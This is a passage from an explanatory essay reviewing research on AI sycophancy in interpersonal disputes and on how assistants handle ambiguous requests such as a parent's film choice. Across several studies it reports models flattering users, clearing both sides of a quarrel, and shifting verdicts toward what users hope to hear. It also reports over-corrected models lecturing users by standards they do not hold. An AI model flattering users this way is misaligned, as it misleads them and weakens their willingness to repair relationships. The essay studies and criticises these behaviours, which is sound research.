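If the assistant endorses both people in 40 disputes, at least 40 of its verdicts are wrong, because one of the two verdicts in each dispute must be wrong. Condemning both people in another 10 disputes adds 10 more. In the remaining 50, the assistant is either right about both people or wrong about both, so the total is between 50 and 150. The check therefore gives only a minimum number of wrong verdicts. An assistant that always sided with the older person would never endorse both, but it could still be wrong in every dispute where the younger one was right.

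The minimum also depends on only one person being in the right. In the cottage quarrel, it may have been reasonable for the man to ask for the money and for his friend to be upset. If so, an assistant that told each of them they had behaved acceptably might be correct.

Another problem is that if GPT-4o leaves out the worst thing someone did when it rewrites a post, a model that clears that person may be judging the text correctly. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang's short audit of the benchmark, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The audit also found a lower rate for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, than for DeepSeek V3 (49% against 66%).

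The man can try the check by describing the quarrel as his friend would and pasting the description into a new conversation. He may leave out her best arguments without meaning to, so it would be better to ask her to write the description.

### Newer models and their apps

Models from 2026 still often clear both people. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the check with 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through its consumer website and through its API, the connection programmers use. Most research on sycophancy relies on APIs, but the man with the cottage would probably use the website or an app.

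ChatGPT cleared both people 24 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both less often on the website (43%) than through the API (82%). Developers may give a model extra instructions on a consumer site, such as to sound warm, but Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the differences. Their pairs came from the same rewritten posts, so some pairs probably lack important details too.

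These results make it hard to say whether a model is sycophantic without specifying where it was tested. They also suggest that developers who run the both-sides check should run it on the product people use.

### With and without the hoped-for answer

The other check is to give an assistant the same case twice, once in neutral words and once in words that show which answer the user hopes for. The man might end one version with "Was I fair?" and the other with "Please tell me I was fair, I feel terrible about this." The second version adds no facts about the cottage, the money or her father, so the assistant should reach the same verdict, though it has good reason to deliver it more gently.

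Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant clears the user in 45 of 100 quarrels when the wording is neutral, and in 70 when he adds that he hopes he was fair. At least 25 verdicts moved towards what he wanted. Some verdicts would vary between runs even with the same wording, so a tester should run each version several times. Klem and Peters ran every pair three times on the websites, and in 91% of cases all three runs gave the same result on whether the model cleared both people.

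To test whether a user's wishes change the assistant's verdict, the tester has to add only a hope to the prompt. "My sister thinks I was fair" is weak evidence about the quarrel, so it could reasonably affect a model's answer. The user's hope may also differ from his stated belief. If he writes "I think I did something wrong", he may want the assistant to contradict him. Cheng, Lee and colleagues point out that a reply such as "You did what's right for you" disagrees with his statement and still flatters him.

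An assistant can pass one check and fail the other. One that sides with whoever tells the story will approve whether or not the user adds a hope, so only the both-sides check exposes it. Another might judge neutral accounts consistently but give in when someone pleads. ELEPHANT gives some evidence that these weaknesses are separate. Gemini was the least sycophantic of the models it tested, but an earlier study had ranked a Gemini model as the most sycophantic. That study mostly tested whether models gave up correct factual answers to agree with users.

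Training may be part of the cause. Cheng and colleagues examined annotators' choices between replies to requests for advice, the kind of data that developers train models on. The preferred replies validated the user in 38% of cases and the rejected ones in 33%. The preferred replies were also more often indirect, though both gaps were small.

### What agreement does to the person who asks

The man might not believe a flattering answer, and then it would do little harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the Reddit forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which replied eight times. The researchers had set up the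 chatbot to side with some of them.

Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. After the live chat, people whose chatbot had taken their side rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right and about half a point (10%) less willing to make repairs. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people's ratings of how far they were in the right rose by 62% and 43%, and their willingness to make repairs fell by 28% and 21%.

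Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no clear difference, and neither did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the experiment that varied the supposed writer, flattery affected people more when they considered their adviser more objective. This fits the worry about hollowing, because an approving verdict does more damage when it seems to come from an impartial test.

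Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report one possible explanation in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. After such a conversation, the man could have a detailed account of his disappointment about the holiday and almost nothing about the hospital.

The experiments measured what people intended just after reading a reply or finishing a chat, not whether they later apologised. In the imagined disputes, the comparison reply criticised the participant, so part of the gap may be because criticism made people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tries to separate the effects of agreement and criticism by comparing an agreeing AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges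 users.

Warning people does not seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a banner that added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both banners slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but neither had a detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Every participant had a flattering chatbot, so the study isn't further evidence that flattery has these effects, and it used an older model. It does suggest that a general disclaimer doesn't make it harmless for an assistant to judge users fair just because they want to hear it.

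### What the assistant remembers

Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. This could help the man keep to his own standard by letting the assistant remind him in August of the rule he wrote in January. The stored facts could also lead the assistant to judge his quarrel differently because of who he is.

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 422 questions on topics such as work, money and relationships. None had a single correct answer, and human reviewers had agreed that the answer shouldn't depend on who was asking. To imitate stored memory, the researchers put a fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, before each question. They then compared the reasoning four models wrote with and without that fact.

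Another model labelled each step of the reasoning with the kind of value it relied on, such as preventing harm or respecting someone's feelings. Suppose the steps without the fact are "protective, practical, social", and with it they become "personal, practical, social". One of the three labels no longer matches, so one of the study's two measures would give a drift score of 1/3. (When the steps don't line up so neatly, the method finds the alignment with the fewest mismatches.)

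All ten kinds of personal fact changed all four models' reasoning more than meaningless additions such as extra spaces did. The average shift ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, which is medium to large. Facts about disability or being transgender tended to have the strongest effects. Further training reduced the shift in three smaller models but didn't remove it.

The study compares the labels on the steps, not the conclusions, so it doesn't show that verdicts changed. Fang and colleagues say that final answers "often remain plausible", but a plausible answer may still have changed, since both "you were fair" and "you weren't" would be plausible about the cottage. The stored facts also described who the users were, not what they hoped to hear, so the study doesn't show that reasoning shifted towards their wishes either. A researcher could test whether verdicts change by giving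 a model the same quarrel with and without a stored profile, as with the hoped-for answer, and counting the changes.

### The assistant that lectures

A developer who worries about this could make the opposite mistake. Suppose the assistant replies that true friends never count money, that the man has put property before compassion, and that he should reflect on why. He and his friend may both come from families where people pay what they agreed to and would find it insulting to be let off. If so, the assistant has projected onto him a standard that neither of them holds and judged him by it, which can feel like honesty to its developers.

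Simple fixes for flattery can produce this result. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues told models to validate users less, the models stopped affirming them almost entirely, even where some affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve the problem, because the models tended to apply the instruction in nearly every case or hardly any.

People seem to like pushback less, though not by much. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality than the others, in both the imagined disputes and the live chats. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which users tended to prefer a flattering AI to one that pushed back. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement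 doesn't always bring more trust, and that the effect depends on the task and how the AI expresses its agreement.

In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who got less flattering replies were more willing to repair their relationships, so a reply can also be useful without being popular. That supports honest disagreement but not necessarily lecturing, because the experiments varied whether a reply took the user's side, not whether it used a standard the user accepts. A man told that he broke his own rule may dislike hearing it and still see the point. If the rule is someone else's, he has a good reason to ignore the verdict, and he may stop asking.

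The assistant can avoid both failures by judging him by a standard he has already accepted and by considering his friend's position. If he has said that he would have expected to pay only half if his own father had been ill, it might write: "She did owe you the money under your agreement. But you told me you'd have expected to pay only half in her position. By that standard, asking for the full £300 wasn't fair. I've only heard your side, and she may see it differently."

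He might instead have said that he would have paid in full without complaint. Unless he has said something else that contradicts this, the assistant should take him at his word and tell him that he treated her as he would expect to be treated. It can add that she may never have agreed to such a strict rule, and that he could ask her.

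## Asking, assuming or showing several readings

The man who quarrelled over the cottage may welcome a clarifying question because he wants a careful verdict, but most people who use a contested word are in more of a hurry. Suppose a mother types "Find a film appropriate for my child" at six o'clock on a Friday. Her son is eight, and the assistant finds three films. The first is a cartoon in which the hero's father dies. The second is an adventure with many sword fights but no deaths. The third is a comedy whose young heroes lie to their parents and never get caught.

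Parents disagree about all three. Some go by the age rating. Some think a child should encounter death in a story before he does in life, and others would rather wait. The assistant can ask the user what she means, choose a reading and tell her which, or show her films that suit different readings.

### What two developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It bases helpfulness on care for people's deeper interests and intentions rather than on "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and interpret their instructions neither too literally nor too freely. The document uses ethical words such as "good" in their ordinary sense.

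An assistant could read the mother's request too literally and return every film with the lowest age rating, including the cartoon, without mentioning the death. It could also read the request too freely and pick a film it expects to improve the boy's character. The ordinary sense of "appropriate" rules out a slasher film, but it doesn't settle whether the cartoon is appropriate, because competent speakers disagree about that. Respect for the mother as an adult favours using her own view. But she is choosing for her son, and the film could give him nightmares.

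In an article about the Model Spec, its rulebook for its models, OpenAI explains that models should follow a "chain of command". They obey the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from the company, developers and users, even if not everyone would like the outcome. The company says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The 2025 editions of the Model Spec tell models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. If a request is unclear, a model should weigh the drawbacks of a wrong assumption against those of asking. In a live conversation it should usually go ahead, and state its assumptions where that helps.

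For the mother, this probably means suggesting a film and saying in a sentence what the model assumed. But if a streaming service has limited its assistant to films with the lowest age rating, it may leave out the adventure even if she doesn't mind sword fights. Claude might well reach a similar answer through judgment, because Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It keeps rules mainly for cases where mistakes are severe, judgment may be unreliable or people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Anthropic admits that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate, and two mothers could make the same request and get different films without learning why.

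Neither company sets a numerical threshold for how likely a misreading must be before the model should ask. Deferring to the user also doesn't settle what a model should assume about a boy nobody has described, because her instruction leaves the disputed part unspecified.

### The argument against one confident reading

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who call this problem ambiguity collapse, start from the idea that unclear words can be useful because they can make people stop and think. Before rankings of American law schools became dominant, applicants read about each school's mission, visited campuses and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Once a ranking defined "best", they could skip that. Similarly, a mother who receives one film labelled "appropriate" may never ask herself whether she minds the cartoon.

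The model also doesn't state its reasons for choosing the film. Suppose it treats violence as the main danger to children and sadness as harmless. If it recommends the cartoon as "appropriate", the user acts on a ranking of dangers that she might reject. This is normative smuggling, and it is hard to correct because the neutral wording makes the judgement look like a fact about the film, so she has no reason to object.

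Gur-Arieh and colleagues' other main worry is the displacement of interpretive authority. When a model settles a meaning that a judge or teacher would otherwise have had to justify, the power to settle it passes to the companies that design and deploy the model. The paper's example is an American insurance dispute that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, which answered yes, though differently worded prompts produced the opposite answer. Most critics of judges consulting models say that the models are unreliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would object even to a reliable model, because the question assumes that there is one correct answer. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions and defend one in public, where a later court could criticise the reasoning.

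They apply the same argument to developers' rulebooks. A model instructed to avoid "harmful" or "biased" answers must still choose among reasonable meanings of those words. They cite an experiment in which a panel of models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. They think it could be more troubling if tighter wording made the models agree, because a disputed choice would then look like the only possible one.

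One could reply that using an age rating also decides for the mother what the word means, and that she may be grateful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a reading, and they consider a single reading a concern only when it causes one of the harms they describe. Her case seems mild if the assistant says "this has the lowest age rating", since she knows what a rating is and can ignore it. It is more serious if she believes the assistant has weighed everything that matters about her son.

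Their remedies apply at several stages:

- In training, developers can reward a model for recognising that a request has several readings, and sometimes for hedging or asking instead of deciding.
- An organisation that uses a model to apply a policy can run it on several paraphrases of that policy. If the verdicts differ, a person looks at the case.
- An interface can show readings side by side with a short reason for each, or let the user switch between "give me your best guess" and "show me alternatives".

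The paraphrase check is easy to run, but it follows from the paper's own argument that the check can miss disputes. If a model always applies one interpretation of what suits children, it will give the same answer to every paraphrase, and the check won't reveal that parents disagree.

### How often systems notice the gap

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and then rewritten because the answer wasn't what they wanted. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the first version most often lacked the scope, such as a period or population (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). Wen, Dong and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail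 from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents.

The responses fell into three groups: the agent asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the results for questions with every kind of detail removed, including the range across the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
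|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13% to 18% | 8% to 33% | 55% to 74% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% to 1% | 13% to 51% | 48% to 87% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5% to 2% | 6% to 18% | 80% to 93% |

When a question lacked only one kind of detail, the agents hardly ever asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked most often, in up to 9.5% of cases where a technical term was missing.

The reports got much worse at answering the original question, with scores falling by 26% to 65% when all the details were removed. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so checking the references would not have revealed the problem. One full question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the words about the operation, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved from 0.83 to 0.42.

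Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports from agents that hadn't noticed a missing detail. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may notice only the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Each score also covers a single report and doesn't account for corrections the user could make after reading it. The missing details were mostly facts about what the user wanted. An agent that doesn't notice that the user left out the population may be even less likely to notice that "appropriate" is contested, but the study didn't test this.

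### Advice that has already chosen

A model can also acknowledge uncertainty and then give advice that makes sense on only one reading. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short descriptions of unclear social situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold or a date who laughed all evening and left without mentioning another meeting. They put each one to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. In 63 of the 72 responses, the model gave advice that presupposed one reading. Gemini did this in all 24 cases, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16.

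Cautious language made little difference. Responses often used words such as "maybe" and "possibly" while still relying on a single explanation. Claude gave the least advice of this kind, but it most often combined cautious wording with a single explanation. For example, a mother might read "every child is different, of course" and still get only one film and one reason.

These figures depend on a strict test and a single coder, and the researchers queried the models in March 2025. Some of the advice was also arguably sensible on any reading. When a friend hadn't repaid a debt, Gemini recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues counted this as closing the question because it treated the debt as an awkward oversight. But talking to the friend is also a good way to find out whether it was one. Their own suggestions allow for such advice, since they want assistants to separate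 what the user reported from what the model inferred, and to look for a response that protects the user whatever the other person meant.

### Learning which question to ask

Asking more often would help little if the questions were poor. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better ones. The model received detailed descriptions of photographs with some details hidden, and could question a simulated user who knew the whole description. It was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovered. With the same number of questions, the untrained model recovered 28% and the trained one 78%. Without any questions, they recovered about 15% and 14%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing.

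The researchers then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people, who looked at a photograph and tried to get an image generator to reproduce it. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.8 questions, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one. They also finished sooner and produced images closer to the photograph. The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, so each conversation contained about 70 more words. Counting only the questions would understate how much people had to read and write.

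The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. In the simulations, when it could choose how many to ask, it asked too few and recovered less than it did with a fixed number.

An assistant could observe the family instead of asking questions, but it might infer the wrong rule. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested a related skill by placing a newcomer among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed an unstated rule, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". Remembering earlier exchanges wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rule. Extra components for inferring rules helped, but unevenly, and the newcomer then copied the group's irrelevant habits along with the rule. Real families' rules are less arbitrary than these, so the evidence is indirect. Still, if this family's last ten films were all non-violent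 cartoons, an agent could easily conclude that the mother insists on cartoons, even if she only objects to violence.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong reading, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of answering a question. Suppose the assistant estimates a 20% chance that the cartoon is wrong for this boy, and rates the harm of that mistake at 50 and the burden of a question at 2. The expected harm is 20% of 50, or 10, which is more than 2, so it should ask. With a possible harm of 50, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 4%. If the worst outcome were a dull evening, rated at 5, the expected harm would be 1 and the assistant should just choose.

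M R and colleagues use a more general version:

value of a question = expected value of the best choice after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

If a suitable film is worth 50 and an unsuitable one nothing, choosing the cartoon now is worth 80% of 50, or 40. After a clear answer, the assistant can choose a suitable film for certain, which is worth 50, so the difference is again 10.

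The general version also shows when the simple rule overrates a question. Asking "Animated or live action?" is worth nothing here, because the answer wouldn't tell the assistant whether the boy can cope with the father's death. A question that would reveal the problem only half the time is worth 5. Suppose there is also a fourth film, about penguins, that hardly any parent would object to and that is worth 48 on every reading. It becomes the best choice without asking, so even a perfect answer adds only 2, and asking subtracts the same amount. The assistant may as well suggest it, for the same reason that an agent who can't check with the man in Birmingham can buy unstunned chicken.

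### Where the rule breaks down

The assistant seldom knows how much harm a mistake would do. If the boy's grandfather died in the spring, the cartoon could ruin more than one evening, and the assistant can't tell this from the mother's message. At a 20% chance of a mistake, a harm somewhere between 5 and 500 gives an expected loss between 1 and 100, so the rule could favor either asking or not asking, depending on the estimate. The assistant also has to guess the chance of a mistake. An agent that hasn't noticed a second reading in effect sets that chance at zero and never asks, which is what most of the unaware agents in the study by Wen and colleagues did.

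The rule can also leave out people other than the user. Suppose her son's friend is staying the night, and his parents don't let him watch sword fights. If the adventure turns out to be wrong, the mother loses 5 and the other family loses 45. The assistant doesn't ask if it counts only her loss, which gives an expected loss of 1, but it does ask if it counts everyone's, which gives 10. But the mother can only tell the assistant what she thinks, and she may not know the other parents' rule. The same problem arises with the siblings and the job applicants in the earlier cases, because the person who can answer is not the only one who stands to lose.

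The formula is hardest to apply when the mother has no settled view, because it assumes that each film already has a value for her and that asking her will reveal it. The people in the image study could look at their target photograph throughout, but M R and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be uncertain or still changing when people delegate a task. The mother may never have considered whether an eight-year-old should watch a father die. She might say no if asked "Are you comfortable with films about death?" but yes if shown a description of the cartoon, in which the hero's friends help him through his grief. Until she has thought about it, there is no correct reading, so the assistant has no probability to put into the rule.

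A clear answer also has limits. It gives the assistant only her conception of "appropriate", and like Dworkin's father, she might welcome a correction. If the assistant asks after she has seen the results, the question can also invite hollowing, as it would with the estate.

### What each option demands of the user

| | What the mother has to do | When it suits her | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
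| A question | Answer before she sees any films | A mistake would be costly and she knows what she thinks | She has no answer ready, or the question misses the point |
| A stated assumption | Read a sentence and object if it's wrong | A mistake would be cheap and easy to undo | She skips the sentence, or doesn't realise there was an alternative |
| Side-by-side results | Read several descriptions and choose | She hasn't made up her mind | She has too much to read, or picks the film her son was already begging for |

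Side-by-side results give the user the most to read but require the least thought from them beforehand. The assistant still decides which readings to include, as the graders in the political-bias tests decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Showing several readings adds little work for the user when they want a film, since people expect a list anyway. The assistant could offer the cartoon and the adventure with a line about each: "Gentle, but the hero's father dies" and "Lots of sword fights, but nobody is killed". Three full research reports on three readings of a question would be a burden.

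Stating an assumption is the least burdensome option for the user if it comes first and names something the user can reject. "I looked for films without violence, but I didn't exclude sad ones" does this, as does reporting a fairness criterion to the siblings. Wen and colleagues point out that someone who discovers a misunderstanding only after a long report has to work out what went wrong and start again. That is a reason to ask before a long task, even when a quick reply would need no question. Similarly, if an agent that rents films tells her what it assumed only after it has paid and her son has started watching, she can't do much with the information.
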